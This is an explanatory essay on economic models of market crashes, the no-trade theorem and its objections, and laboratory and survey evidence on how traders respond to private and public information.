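Suppose an asset will turn out to be worth either $100 or nothing, each trader deals in one share, and an account costs $3. A trader gets a bad signal that is right 60% of the time. If the price is $50, she now values the asset at $40, so she sells. But if a run of good signals has already raised the price to $95, the same bad signal lowers her valuation only to about $92.70. Selling would gain her less than the account costs, so she waits. Ten traders like her may be waiting, and if the market knew all their signals, the price would be about $25.

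Then someone receives a bad signal that is right 95% of the time. He thinks the asset is worth only $50, so he sells. The others see his sale and hurry to sell too, while the dealer still has to honour the $95 price. Once the dealer infers their signals from their orders, the price falls to about $1.70.

Lee's model comes closer than Romer's to the pattern of a long calm that ends suddenly. But the rush depends on the dealer being unable to change the price until the round of trading ends. The dealer loses heavily as a result, and a real dealer would have strong reason to lower the price after the first few sales.

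### Traders who do not know how many others know

In the models so far, the bad news stays hidden because some people do not trade on it. Abreu and Brunnermeier's *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003) describes a market in which many professionals know a share is overpriced and choose to keep it.

The price starts to outgrow the share's value at a date nobody knows. Enthusiasts who believe in a "new economy" keep it rising. Rational arbitrageurs find out about the overpricing one after another, and none knows whether they learned of it before or after most of the others. Each has too little money to affect the price alone. The enthusiasts can buy only a limited number of shares, and once enough arbitrageurs have sold, the price falls to the share's value.

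An arbitrageur who stays in the market earns the extra growth but risks being caught in the crash. Let *g* be the growth rate of the price, *r* the interest rate, *h* the chance of a crash per month, and β the fraction of the price that a crash would wipe out. She should sell when

*h* × β > *g* − *r*.

If the price grows 2% a month faster than the interest rate and a crash would cut the price by 40%, she should sell once the chance of a crash in the coming month is above 5%.

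To see how long the bubble lasts, suppose the share's value grows at the interest rate, the arbitrageurs find out about the overpricing at an even rate over 40 months, and the crash comes when half of them have sold. Each waits equally long after finding out, and the overpricing was equally likely to begin at any date. Since there has been no crash, an arbitrageur who is about to sell knows that fewer than half have sold before her. She is equally likely to be anywhere in the first half, so the crash could come at any time in the next 20 months, and the chance that it comes in the next month is about 5%.

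If everyone sold immediately after finding out, the crash would come after 20 months and wipe out 33% of the price. The expected loss from staying in for another month would be 5% × 33%, or 1.65%, which is less than the 2% gain, so waiting is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile when the overpricing reaches 40% of the price, which takes about 25½ months. Each arbitrageur therefore holds an overpriced share for about 5½ months before selling. By the time of the crash, almost two thirds of them know about the overpricing.

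The slower the knowledge spreads, the larger the bubble becomes. Here, its size at the crash is the monthly extra growth multiplied by the number of months before half the arbitrageurs know, or 2% × 20 = 40%. If the knowledge spreads slowly enough, the arbitrageurs never burst the bubble, and it lasts until it reaches the largest size that Abreu and Brunnermeier allow.

As in Hart and Tauman's model, many people know a fact that is not common knowledge. After 20 months, half the arbitrageurs know that the share is overpriced. It takes 40 months for half of them to know that half of them know this, and by then the crash has already happened.

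An announcement that says nothing about the share's value can bring the crash forward if arbitrageurs treat it as a signal to sell together. But if too few of them know by then that the share is overpriced, their selling doesn't cause a crash. Everyone then learns that the overpricing began later than they had feared, and even those who had already sold buy back in. A temporary drop in price can have the same two outcomes. A date that everyone can foresee makes no difference, because each arbitrageur would want to sell just before it.

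Abreu and Brunnermeier quote Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's Quantum Fund and held internet stocks he knew were overvalued: "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." His account fits the model well, but it would also fit a manager who was too confident about his timing.

The model assumes, rather than explains, that the price rises at a fixed rate until the crash, whatever the arbitrageurs do. If each sale lowered the price a little, the arbitrageurs could work out when the overpricing began and how many others knew about it. Abreu and Brunnermeier expect their main results to hold in a market with noisier prices, but did not model one. The model also requires the enthusiasts, because their losses pay for the arbitrageurs' profits. Without such losses, Tirole's argument would rule out the bubble.

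### Selling that looks like bad news

Some investors sell because the price has fallen, not because they have learned anything. Portfolio insurance, which was popular in the 1980s, limits a fund's losses by selling shares automatically as prices drop. In a 1990 model by the economists Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland, other traders cannot see how much of the selling is automatic and mistake some of it for a reaction to bad news.

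Suppose insured funds sell a million more shares for every dollar the price falls. If other traders recognise that these sales come from insured funds, they buy the shares at a small discount, and each million lowers the price by 10 cents. A $1 fall from some other cause then grows to 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + ..., or about $1.11. But if the other traders suspect that the sellers know something they don't, each million may lower the price by 80 cents, and the same $1 fall grows to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ..., or $5.

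If the effect reached a full dollar per million, each round of selling would cause another just as large, and the price would drop until the funds had less to sell or new buyers appeared. In Gennotte and Leland's model, the same number of shares on sale can have two prices, a high one at which the funds have sold little and a low one at which they have sold a great deal. A slight increase in supply can remove the high price, and the price then falls straight to the low one.

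Even a few traders who can recognise automatic selling make the market much steadier. The jump might also shrink if traders could anticipate it, because they would start to sell before the price reached the point where it jumps. Gennotte and Leland's model covers only one period, so traders in it cannot sell early.

### Optimists who buy with borrowed money

Debt can magnify a disagreement even when nobody has private information. Simsek (2012), in *Belief Disagreements and Collateral Constraints*, studies optimists who have little money of their own. They borrow from pessimists to buy an asset, which they offer as security. If the asset turns out to be worth less than the debt, the lender gets only the asset.

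In the following example, two different optimists value an asset at $110, and a lender values it at $100:

| Result | Asset pays | Lender's probability | Optimist who doubts the bad result | Optimist who expects the good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | $60 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Normal | $100 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Good | $140 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 7/12 |

A borrower who promises to repay $100 will repay only $60 in the bad case. The lender values the promise at (60 + 100 + 100)/3, or $86.67, and lends that much. The optimist who expects the good result agrees with the lender about the chance of default, so she also expects to repay $86.67 and considers the loan fair. The optimist who doubts the bad result expects to repay $93.33, so she considers the same loan expensive.

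Suppose the optimists have $20 of their own for each unit of the asset on sale. If they all expect the good result, they borrow $86.67 per unit and bid the price up to $106.67. If they all doubt the bad result, the price is only $100, which is what the lender would pay. At any higher price, they would choose to borrow only the $60 they are certain to repay, and with their own $20 that would not be enough to buy the whole supply.

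So if the disagreement shifts from how good things could get to how likely a disaster is, the price can fall from $106.67 to $100 without anyone changing their overall valuation. Simsek suggests that such a shift happened between the housing boom and the financial crisis. He cites an estimate by the economist John Geanakoplos that buyers of certain mortgage-backed securities had to pay about 6% of the price with their own money in 2006 and more than 80% in 2009. A dollar of their own money could therefore buy almost $17 worth of these securities in 2006 but only about $1.25 in 2009.

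This result holds without a ban on short selling, unlike Hong and Stein's. People who lend shares to short sellers also worry about default, because a short seller may be unable to return the shares if their price rises sharply. When the disagreement is about good outcomes, lenders' fear of default limits the pessimists more than the optimists.

The model has only two dates, so it includes a high price and a low one but does not describe the fall between them. Simsek (2021), in *The Macroeconomics of Financial Speculation*, argues that changes in lenders' beliefs about very bad outcomes can explain both the start and the collapse of bubbles built on debt. But he takes those beliefs as given. If bad economic news made lenders more afraid, the crash began with an external shock, and the debt only made it larger.

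### How these models differ from Hart and Tauman's

| Model | Does it derive a price? | What sets off the fall? | Should the price recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart and Tauman | There is no price | Nothing after the first day | Not on average |
| Hong and Stein | Yes | An optimist's bad news | Not on average |
| Romer | Yes, by simulation | A small, known change in supply | Not on average |
| Lee | Yes, but it is fixed within each round | One trader's very strong signal | Not on average |
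| Abreu and Brunnermeier | Only the date of the crash | Nothing, or an event that many traders notice | Only after a failed attack |
| Gennotte and Leland | Yes | A small, unseen change in supply | Not necessarily, even if supply returns to normal |
| Simsek | Yes, for a single date | A change in what people disagree about | Only if lenders become less afraid |

Taken strictly, the claim that disagreement needs a trading limit or a hidden weakness to cause a crash is false, because Alice and Bob can both sell freely and have no debts. But their information does stay hidden for days, and in Hart and Tauman's main examples Bob's valuation falls by 11% at most. The claim is more convincing for large falls, although most of these models produce the larger fall by adding an outside trigger. Romer's crash happens without news, but the extra shares come from outside the market, so they count as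 an external shock.

Abreu and Brunnermeier's crash comes closest to being large without a trigger. On the day it happens, one more arbitrageur decides to sell, months after finding out that the share was overpriced. But the crash is large because the price rose beforehand, and that rise comes from an assumption about irrational buyers, not from the arbitrageurs' disagreement.

Most of these models also don't explain why sudden falls are more common than sudden rises. Reversing the signals in Lee's model produces a rush to buy, and Hart and Tauman's traders can both turn into buyers. Hong and Stein do explain it, because a short-sale constraint hides bad news but not good news. Abreu and Brunnermeier's bubble can only burst downwards, but that is because they assume the price starts too high.

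How the price moves after a crash may help to tell the explanations apart. Brunnermeier sorts crash models into four classes. In the first, buyers temporarily run short of money, so the price should recover quickly once they find more. In the second, the market can settle at more than one price and jumps from a high one to a low one, where it may stay. In the third, a bubble bursts, and there is no reason to expect the price to return to its old level. In the fourth, which he calls lumpy information aggregation, traders suddenly learn something that had been hidden. The new price is closer to the right one, so it should not recover quickly.

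The main example of a money shortage is a model that the economist Sanford Grossman wrote before the crash of October 1987. Investors can protect themselves by buying put options, which give them the right to sell at a fixed price, or by using portfolio insurance, which imitates such options. If they buy real options, the option price shows how many people want protection, and other traders keep enough money ready to buy when the market falls. Portfolio insurance doesn't reveal this demand, so other traders keep too little money ready. The price then falls too far and recovers when buyers can move money out of other investments. Brunnermeier thinks this fits the brief panic of 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed, better than the longer-lasting fall of 1987.

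Hart and Tauman's model belongs with Hong and Stein's, Romer's and Lee's in the class of hidden information, but a single recovery after a crash would not count against it. In the nine-state example, Alice and Bob value the share at about $67 after the crash on day 5. Two times out of three, the earnings hold up and the share's value rises to $100. Otherwise it becomes worthless. Recoveries are therefore common after such crashes, but buying after every one of these crashes would make no profit on average, whereas buying after every crash caused by a shortage of money would. Telling the two kinds of crash apart takes a record of many crashes, and the largest ones are rare.

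## Would the traders keep trading if they allowed for what the other side knows?

According to the no-trade theorem, nobody should trade on the four quiet days in Hart and Tauman's model. Alice and Bob share a prior and trade only because of their private information, yet Bob buys and Alice sells on all four days. Each learns from the other's order after the day ends, but neither considers beforehand what the other's willingness to trade would imply.

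Hart and Tauman raise this objection themselves. If Alice and Bob are the only traders, an order goes through only when they are on opposite sides. On day 4 Bob knows that Alice will sell only in states 1, 2 and 3. The chance of the bad event in those states is 1/3, so by his own rule he should sell. If he conditions his order on being filled, allowing for what Alice's willingness to trade reveals, he will not buy.

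### Somebody loses on every quiet day

The problem is not confined to day 4. Suppose again that the share is worth $100 if earnings hold up and nothing if they fall, so that a cutoff of 0.3 corresponds to a fixed price of $70. The table shows what happens on average across all the states in which Alice sells to Bob:

| Day | States in which Alice sells to Bob | Chance of the bad event | Average value of the share | Who loses on average |
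|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | 1/4 | $75.00 | Alice, by $5.00 |
| 2 | 1 to 6 | 1/3 | $66.67 | Bob, by $3.33 |
| 3 | 1 to 4 | 1/4 | $75.00 | Alice, by $5.00 |
| 4 | 1 to 3 | 1/3 | $66.67 | Bob, by $3.33 |

A different price would only change who loses, because one trader's gain is the other's loss.

A short argument shows that no example can avoid this. Suppose each trader correctly predicts in which states the other would accept, and trades only if the trade still looks right given that acceptance. Let *T* be the set of states in which Alice sells and Bob buys on a given day. In the part of *T* inside each of Alice's blocks, the chance of the bad event must be at least 0.3, or she would not sell. These parts together make up *T*, so the chance across all of *T* is also at least 0.3. The same reasoning with Bob's blocks puts it below 0.3. Both cannot be true under a common prior, so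 *T* is empty.

In the nine-state example, such traders would reach this conclusion in four steps before placing a single order:

1. If Alice has {7, 8, 9}, Bob buys only in states 7 and 8, where the share is sound, so she should not sell.
2. If Bob has {5, 6, 7, 8}, Alice therefore sells only in states 5 and 6, where the chance of the bad event is 1/2, so he should not buy.
3. If Alice has {4, 5, 6}, Bob therefore buys only in state 4, so she should not sell.
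4. If Bob has {1, 2, 3, 4}, Alice therefore sells only in states 1, 2 and 3, so he should not buy.

These steps rule out the same states in the same order as the four days of trading. Hart and Tauman's traders need four days because they learn from each trade only after making it.

The five-signal bet between Ruth and Omar, which comes from Milgrom and Stokey (1982), shows the same difference. If the signal is 3 and both reason fully, they never have a reason to bet. If they instead offered each other the bet every day and learned only from the previous day's result, they would bet on the first two days. The first bet would rule out signals 1 and 5, and the second would rule out 2 and 4. On the third day they would know the chances were even and stop if they were at all averse to risk.

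They could also avoid losing money by talking first. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) models two people who gradually reveal their information as they discuss whether a proposed bet is acceptable. If they share a prior and know each other's partitions, the discussion alone reveals enough to make the bet unacceptable.

### Different priors do not bring the crash back

The averaging argument fails if Alice and Bob have different priors, because their averages over *T* use different probabilities. They may then trade even if each allows for what the other knows, but this does not restore the crash.

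On day 4, Bob's order goes through only in states 1, 2 and 3, so he must ask what he would do if he knew that the true state was one of these. If he would sell, he already refuses to buy on day 4, and the fourth quiet day never happens. If he would still buy, he has no reason to change his mind on day 5, when he learns that the state is one of these three, and there is no crash.

The same applies to the last quiet day in any version with only two traders. Bob can take into account in the morning whatever he will learn from Alice's sale by the evening, since he gets the share only if she sells. Different priors can explain why two people keep trading with each other, but not why a buyer who reasons this way would start selling just because the other side kept selling.

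### Other traders fill the orders

Hart and Tauman reply that Alice and Bob need not trade with each other. Other traders can take the opposite side while Alice and Bob, as the major players in the market, watch each other's orders. Bob's order on day 4 then goes through whether or not Alice sells. He learns nothing about her from getting the share, so he expects the share he buys for $70 to be worth $75.

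This works only if the other traders fill orders almost regardless of what Alice and Bob do. The calm lasts the full four days only if Alice would sell on day 1 with any of her blocks, including {7, 8, 9}. Bob buys in states 7 and 8 but sells in state 9. Suppose her order always goes through when Bob is buying, and goes through with probability *g* when he is selling too. If she does make a sale, the chance that the state is bad is

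*g* / (2 + *g*),

which is at least 0.3 only if *g* is at least 6/7. A different cutoff can lower this figure, but not below two thirds.

So when Alice and Bob both sell, at least six out of seven of their orders must still find a buyer at the old price. But the crash is also defined as both of them selling. If the other traders are willing to buy that much on day 1, they should be willing to buy it on day 5, and the price would hardly fall. For a large crash, they would have to stop buying at about the same time as Bob, and nothing in the model explains why they would.

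If the other traders were also rational, shared the prior and had no need for cash or insurance, the no-trade theorem would apply to the whole market. During the calm they only pass shares from Alice to Bob, so as a group they break even. They lose on the day the calm ends, when Alice and Bob both want to trade in the same direction. If they filled both orders at $70, one share each, they would lose an average of about $47 across the nine states. They must therefore be willing to lose money or get some benefit from trading that makes up for the loss.

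Lubensky and Smith (2014), in *Learning from Speculating and the No Trade Theorem*, suggest that the benefit could be learning about one's own skill. In their model, traders do not know how good they are at judging assets and can find out only by trading. In their simplest example, half the newcomers are good traders, whose signals about part of an asset's value are always right, and half are bad traders, whose signals are coin tosses. Everyone can trade for two periods. All the newcomers try to trade in the first, but only those whose signal turned out well try again in the second.

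As a result, 83 of every 160 people willing to trade are good traders. A newcomer has only an even chance of being one, so newcomers lose on average in their first trade. But those who do well can expect to profit from the next group of newcomers, and in this example the expected profit exactly cancels the expected loss. If the same people met for only one period, nobody would trade.

Newcomers like these could rationally fill Alice's and Bob's orders. But they would trade on their own signals, which would make the market harder to interpret. Alice and Bob would have to study everyone's orders, not just each other's, and could probably no longer rule out possibilities in a neat sequence.

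### Traders who follow simple rules

Another defence is that people follow rules, such as selling whenever bad earnings look likely enough, rather than working out the best possible order. Hart and Tauman leave open where their traders' cutoff comes from. If Alice and Bob simply follow the rule, the example works even with no other traders in the market.

The drawback is that Bob then has an odd mix of abilities. By day 5 he has worked out what Alice would have done on each earlier day if she had had information that he knows she doesn't have. Yet on day 4 he fails to see that he can buy only if she sells. A trader who always ignored the link between other people's information and their orders would make the same mistake on day 4, but would also have learned nothing by day 5. The crash therefore requires a trader who ignores this link before each trade but understands it perfectly afterwards.

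Mistakes don't always lead to speculation, either. Geanakoplos (1989) studied people who process information badly, for example by overlooking what it means when something doesn't happen. He found exact conditions under which such people still cannot speculate in equilibrium. They must never be certain of something false, they must know what they know, and their possible pieces of information must fit together in a particular way. The conditions that stop people from agreeing to disagree are weaker. Anyone who explains speculation by traders' mistakes must therefore show that the mistakes are of a kind that allows it.

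In state 1, Alice can foresee the crash, but the rule also stops her from using that foresight. A trader who understood how others read her orders could even mislead them.

Suppose that in state 1 Alice buys on day 4 instead of selling. Bob concludes that the state is 4 and that the share is worth $100. Alice has paid $70 for a share worth $66.67, but she can now sell shares to Bob for almost $100 each. Starting from state 5, as Hart and Tauman suggest, makes this deception riskier but still possible. Alice then knows only that the state is 4, 5 or 6, and she could buy on day 2 to convince Bob that it is 7 or 8. This works in states 5 and 6. In state 4, Bob would know that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he would know that Alice's information could not be {7, 8, 9} and would realise that something was wrong.

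Hart and Tauman suggest assuming many traders who all know what Alice knows, which protects better against deception. None of them could mislead Bob alone, and each would rather someone else bear the cost of trying. Bob would have good reason to doubt what a single large trader's orders mean.

### Prices that reveal more than "buy" or "sell"

A separate objection is that people in a real market reveal more about their opinions than whether they are buying or selling. The calm survives only if what they reveal is crude enough. Suppose, as before, that state 5 is 2% likelier than the ordinary states and state 9 is 4% likelier. Alice then values the share at about $66.7, $66.2 or $65.8, depending on her block. Bob values it at $75, about $74.6 or nothing. Each day, Alice names the lowest price she would accept and Bob names the highest price he would pay, but the exchange allows only certain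 prices:

| Prices allowed | Alice's price, by block | Bob's price, by block | Quiet days in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of $10 | $70, $70, $70 | $70, $70, $0 | 4 |
| Whole dollars | $67, $67, $66 | $75, $74, $0 | 2 |
| Dollars and cents | $66.67, $66.23, $65.79 | $75.00, $74.62, $0 | 1 |

If Alice and Bob's prices are in multiples of $10, they reveal no more than orders to buy or sell would. If the prices are in whole dollars, those on the first day rule out every state except 1 to 4, and Alice shows the next day that the state is not 4. If the prices are in cents, Alice's first price reveals her block, and Bob wants to sell the next day.

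This is the market version of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's result that long delays are exceptional when people announce exact probabilities. Their *Rational Dialogues* shows how carefully an exception has to be designed. To add a step to the start of a conversation, they add two states to each of the speaker's blocks, one in which the event happens and one in which it doesn't. They choose the probabilities of these states so that every block gives exactly the same posterior, and the speaker's announcement therefore reveals nothing. The listener would have been certain whether the event happens in any of the added states, so the listener's reply rules them out and the original conversation begins.

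A real price gives more information than a plain order to buy or sell, but less than an exact probability. It moves in small steps, but it also mixes Alice's orders with everyone else's, and this noise can hide her block as effectively as rounding does. The noise would also make it harder for Bob to notice that she was still selling on day 4.

If the price fully reflected what both traders knew, there would be no crash in state 1. Under the assumptions of Milgrom and Stokey's second theorem, an equilibrium with such a price always exists. Three of the nine states are bad, so the share is worth $66.67 on average before anyone learns anything. Alice's and Bob's combined information narrows the possibilities to states 1, 2 and 3, one of which is bad, so the share is still worth $66.67. This equilibrium price therefore does not meet Hart and Tauman's condition for adding prices, which is that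 traders continue to infer the same things from what they see.

### Where nobody has to agree

An attack, unlike a trade, needs no consent from the other side. The objection about filled orders therefore does not apply to Mathews and Bagchi's use of the mechanism to explain war. In *Conflict without an Apparent Cause*, a war costs side A 6 and side B 3, whoever starts it. If conditions favour A, it also takes 12 from B. If they favour B, it takes 8 from A. Let *q* be the chance that conditions favour B. Side A then attacks if

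6(1 − *q*) − 14*q* ≥ 0, or *q* ≤ 3/10,

and side B attacks if

5*q* − 15(1 − *q*) ≥ 0, or *q* ≥ 3/4.

A side that expects an attack gains nothing by striking first, because its payoff is the same either way. Bluffing is also difficult. In their simplest example, when the better-informed side, B, has poor prospects, it puts *q* at 0.2 and expects to lose 11 in a war. B would like to look strong, but in this model it can do so only by starting the war it wants to avoid. The switch from waiting to attacking is therefore easier to justify than Bob's switch from buying to selling.

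Both the trading and the war versions assume that everyone sees each day's actions at the same time. This assumption matters because even slight uncertainty about timing can prevent new common knowledge, as computer scientists have known for decades. Suppose a message takes either one or two seconds to arrive, and the receiver does not know when it was sent. Two seconds after sending it, the sender knows that it has arrived. But the receiver may think the sender cannot be sure yet, and each further level of knowledge takes more time, so they never reach all the levels that common knowledge requires.

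Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, solve this by defining common knowledge in terms of what each person knows at their own moment in the exchange. When the sender sends a note, they know that the receiver will know what it says on receiving it, and so on. A note carried by a pigeon that takes seven to eight hours can then create common knowledge, as long as the pigeon is certain to arrive.

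With this definition they prove a version of Aumann's theorem. They also show that two people who exchange time-stamped messages in Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's setting reach agreement despite the delays. The no-trade theorem also extends to traders who click to confirm a deal at different times. Timing therefore does not favor either side of the dispute. The old definition would not have been a serious problem for Hart and Tauman's nine states anyway, because Bob needs only a few levels of knowledge to change his mind, and with delays of seconds he would reach them long before the next day's trading. A lost report would matter more, since Bob could no longer be sure what Alice had seen.

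### Do people allow for what the other side knows?

Economists have tested this in the laboratory, where they can control what people know and whether they have any other reason to trade. The simplest tests use bets like the one between Ruth and Omar, where a few steps of reasoning show that nobody should bet. *No-Trade in the Laboratory* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2008) summarises two such experiments. In the first, by Doron Sonsino and colleagues, people bet often and cut back only slowly with experience. Ylva Søvik repeated the experiment with higher stakes and asked players to decide in advance how they would respond to each possible piece of information. Her players bet much less, and their choices fitted two to four steps of reasoning.

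Shallow reasoning may not be the whole explanation. In *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting*, Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues studied bets that lose the players money as a group. They found that people often took losing bets even when limited reasoning, combined with a dislike of losses, implied that they should not bet.

In *No Trade*, Carrillo and Palfrey (2007) let people choose their own prices. They ran seven sessions with 86 Princeton students, who each played 20 rounds with changing partners. Each round, the computer gave a buyer and a seller each a private random number from 0 to 100. Depending on the session, the asset was worth the average, the smaller or the larger of the two numbers, and both players knew which. Either the seller made a single offer, or both players named a price at the same time in an auction. Since the two numbers fully determined the value, there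 was no risk to share and no reason for both sides to trade.

They traded in 17% to 32% of the pairings, depending on the version. *No trade* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2011), the published paper on the study, gives a range of 19% to 35%. Sellers lost on average in five of the six versions.

A rough calculation shows why. In the version where the asset was worth the average of the two numbers and the seller made an offer, sellers with a 40 typically asked for about 58. That price looks profitable if the buyer's number is 50 on average, since the asset is then worth 45. But a buyer who likewise assumes that the seller's number is 50 accepts only if his own is at least 66. Buyers who accept then have an average number of 83, so the asset is worth about 61.5 and the seller loses 3.5. The actual sellers in this version lost an average of 4.6 per sale. A seller with a 40 could have avoided any risk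 of loss by asking for 70, the most the asset could be worth.

Carrillo and Palfrey compared their results with the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin's model of "cursed" beliefs. In its extreme form, people know how often others accept but ignore that acceptance depends on what the others know. Bob makes this mistake on day 4. The model fits much of the behaviour in the versions with a single offer. The players did not clearly improve with practice, even though they saw their partner's number and decision after every round. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, trade fell in four of the six versions and rose in the other two.

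Angrisani and colleagues did find that people learn. They recruited 280 people, mostly students at University College London, for seven versions of a market, with eight traders in each session. The traders first spent 30 rounds learning how two clues related to an asset's value, then traded for another 30, usually with one clue each. In each trading round, they named a price at which they would buy and a higher one at which they would sell. Each trader could trade with the four people who had the other clue, so 16 trades were possible per round.

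The experiment mainly compared markets where trade only moved money from one person to another with markets where both sides also earned 5 pence per trade. The payment gave people a good reason to trade, so those markets showed how much trade to expect when the theorem does not apply. The experimenters also ran markets in which everyone saw both clues, to measure how much people would trade just because they were bored or thought they were supposed to.

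In the first few rounds, people traded about as much without the extra payment as with it. Trade then fell substantially in the markets without it and held steady in the others. People who had lost money became more cautious and left a wider gap between their buying and selling prices. The fall was greatest where clues rather than chance explained most of the asset's value, which probably made it harder to blame a loss on bad luck.

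The results of the two experiments may differ because people had different amounts of practice. Traders in London kept the same kind of clue throughout and faced four others in each of 30 rounds, while players in Princeton switched between buying and selling and met one partner in each of 20 rounds. In both experiments, many people began by ignoring what the other side's acceptance meant, which supports the defence of Hart and Tauman's traders as people who follow simple rules. The London results suggest that people rely less on such rules when they see their losses. Alice and Bob do not find out how the company did until after the crash, so they could not learn from losses during a single calm period. Traders who had been through many such episodes might stop trading sooner.

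These experiments test whether people think ahead about a trade. Bob must also learn from what Alice does not do. The economist Roberto Weber tested whether people can do this in 2001, with a game based on the puzzle of the messy faces. Each player had a type that only the others could see, and had to work it out partly from whether the others acted. Most players drew the right conclusion when it took one step of reasoning, but many failed when they also had to interpret another player's inaction.

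Bob's inference is longer. He learns something from Alice's sale on day 4 only if, in state 4, she would have bought after following the whole chain of exclusions that began with his purchase on day 1.

Bob does not need to be certain that Alice can do all this. Let *π* be the chance, in his view, that she would have worked it out and bought in state 4. After she sells, he puts the chance of the bad event at

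1 / (4 − *π*),

which reaches 0.3 only if *π* is at least 2/3. If he trusts her reasoning less than that, he keeps buying on day 5. He may still change his mind later if she goes on selling, because even a slow thinker would eventually have noticed. Among people like those in the experiments, the calm could therefore last longer than the model predicts, and it might not end at all.

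## Does disagreement over public news make people trade, and does it move prices?

The Princeton and London experiments gave people private information. To test whether traders interpret public news differently, economists need cases in which everyone sees the same news. They also need to distinguish the effect on trading from the effect on price, because disagreement over the news could cause heavy trading without changing the price.

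A standard model of trading after an announcement shows how this can happen. Ruth and Omar can both sell short freely, and neither thinks about reselling later. Each wants more shares the further the price is below their own estimate of the share's value, and a more confident trader wants more shares per dollar of difference. Ruth wants one share per dollar, and Omar, who is more confident, wants three. The company then reports its earnings. Each trader infers a value for the share from the report, and their values may differ, but each gives the inferred value a weight of one share per dollar.

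Let *a* be a trader's shares per dollar before the report, *b* the weight of the report, and *L* the value the trader reads into it. Then

shares bought = *b* × (*L* − average *L*) + (average *a* − *a*) × change in price,

new price = (average *a* × old price + *b* × average *L*) / (average *a* + *b*).

If the price starts at $50, four possible pairs of readings give these results:

| Ruth's reading | Omar's reading | Change in price | Shares Ruth buys from Omar |
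|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | 0 | 0 |
| $56 | $56 | +$2 | 2 |
| $54 | $46 | 0 | 4 |
| $60 | $52 | +$2 | 6 |

The price depends only on the average reading. How far apart the readings are affects the number of shares traded but not the price.

### Heavy trading when the price hardly moves

When Ruth and Omar read the report alike, they trade only if the price changes, and they trade in proportion to the change. Economists can look for this pattern in market data. If all investors interpret announcements identically, there should be little trading on days when an announcement leaves the price unchanged.

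Kandel and Pearson (1995), in *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets*, found heavy trading around earnings announcements even when prices barely moved. They argued that this was inconsistent with most models of trade at the time, which assumed that people interpret public information identically.

Such trading could also come from changed insurance needs, or from people who need cash but wait until after the announcement to sell because they fear that a buyer beforehand would be better informed. Kandel and Pearson therefore ran a second test, which used brokerage analysts' revisions to their earnings forecasts instead of trading data.

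Suppose one analyst expects a company to earn $5 a share and another expects $4. In the standard model of belief revision, a new forecast lies between the old forecast and the figure the announcement implies. If both analysts think it implies the same figure, they cannot move apart in opposite directions, because that figure would have to be above $5 and below $4. They also cannot move towards each other and cross. If the first dropped to $4.30 and the second rose to $4.60, the figure would have to be at most $4.30 and at least $4.60. Kandel and Pearson concluded that real analysts' revisions seemed inconsistent with identical interpretations.

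In *Differential interpretations and trading volume*, Bamber, Barron and Stober measured disagreement by how analysts changed their forecasts of a company's full-year earnings after it announced its earnings for one quarter. Their results support Kandel and Pearson's view that trading that coincides with small price changes reflects differing interpretations of the news.

Forecasts are imperfect evidence because an analyst may have learned something else between the first forecast and the second. But private information could produce the same pattern only if it arrived around many announcements and conflicted from one analyst to the next.

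### What investors do with their own money

An election is a useful test because economists can guess in advance who will welcome the result. In *Belief Disagreement and Portfolio Choice*, Meeuwis, Parker, Schoar and Simester (2018) used account data on millions of American households to study the 2016 presidential election. Afterwards, households that were probably Republican moved towards shares and riskier portfolios, while those that were probably Democratic moved towards safe assets. The difference remained after they allowed for other motives, such as protecting a household's income against the new government's policies. Most of the effect came from a small fraction of investors who made large changes.

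Economists usually have to infer what investors believe, but Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, used survey answers from investors themselves. Every two months from February 2017, the fund company Vanguard sent a short survey to a nearly random sample of its American clients, asking what return they expected from the stock market over the next year and how likely they thought various gains and losses were. By June 2020 there were 46,419 responses, which the economists matched to anonymised records of what the clients owned and traded. The average respondent had more than half a million dollars at Vanguard. These clients have less reason to shade their answers than professional forecasters, who may want to keep their forecasts close to each other's.

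The economists divided the records into intervals between one survey response and the same person's next. They counted an investor as having traded if buying or selling changed the fraction of the portfolio held in shares by at least one percentage point. This happened in 29% of the intervals. The table gives the estimated effect of each one-point change in the return an investor expected:

| Outcome | Effect of a one-point change in expected return |
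|---|---|
| Chance of trading at all | 0.26 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| Chance that a trade is a move into shares | 1.0 point higher if the investor became more optimistic |
| Change in the fraction held in shares, when there is a trade | 0.6 points higher if the investor became more optimistic |

A change of opinion did little to predict whether someone would trade, but it helped predict the direction and size of the trade. The length of the interval alone explained 36% of the variation in whether people traded, and adding their beliefs, portfolios and personal characteristics raised this only to 38%. Giglio and colleagues suggest modelling investors as people who get chances to trade at random times and then act on their current opinions.

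This seems to conflict with the idea that differing interpretations cause a burst of trading after an announcement, but the survey would miss a few days of heavy trading in one company's shares by a small group of active traders. Its questions were about the whole market and came at least two months apart, and Vanguard's clients are more likely than most investors to buy and hold. The election study also found that a few people accounted for most of the response. Kandel and Pearson's evidence is about such short bursts, while the survey is better evidence of what most savers usually do.

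#### Why weak reactions matter for prices

Investors held only 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolios in shares than investors who expected a return one percentage point lower. A textbook model predicts a difference of about 6 points for an investor with ordinary aversion to risk and no trading costs. Among investors who traded often, logged in often and felt very sure of their answers, the difference was 3.6 points, though this estimate is imprecise.

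In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors' average expected return fell by more than four percentage points, but their portfolios changed only a little. Over time, each one-point change in expectations went with a change of 0.23 points in the percentage of the portfolio held in shares, so a fall of that size would reduce shareholdings by only about one point. Prices must therefore depend heavily on the minority who act on their opinions, and on how readily others trade with them.

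Another finding is relevant to the resale premium. Stable differences between people accounted for almost half of the variation in expected one-year returns, while changes shared by everyone accounted for 5%. An older American survey, which ran from 2008 to 2016 and included the financial crisis, gave similar results. Age, wealth, sex and the other characteristics that Giglio and colleagues measured explained very little of the difference in optimism between people.

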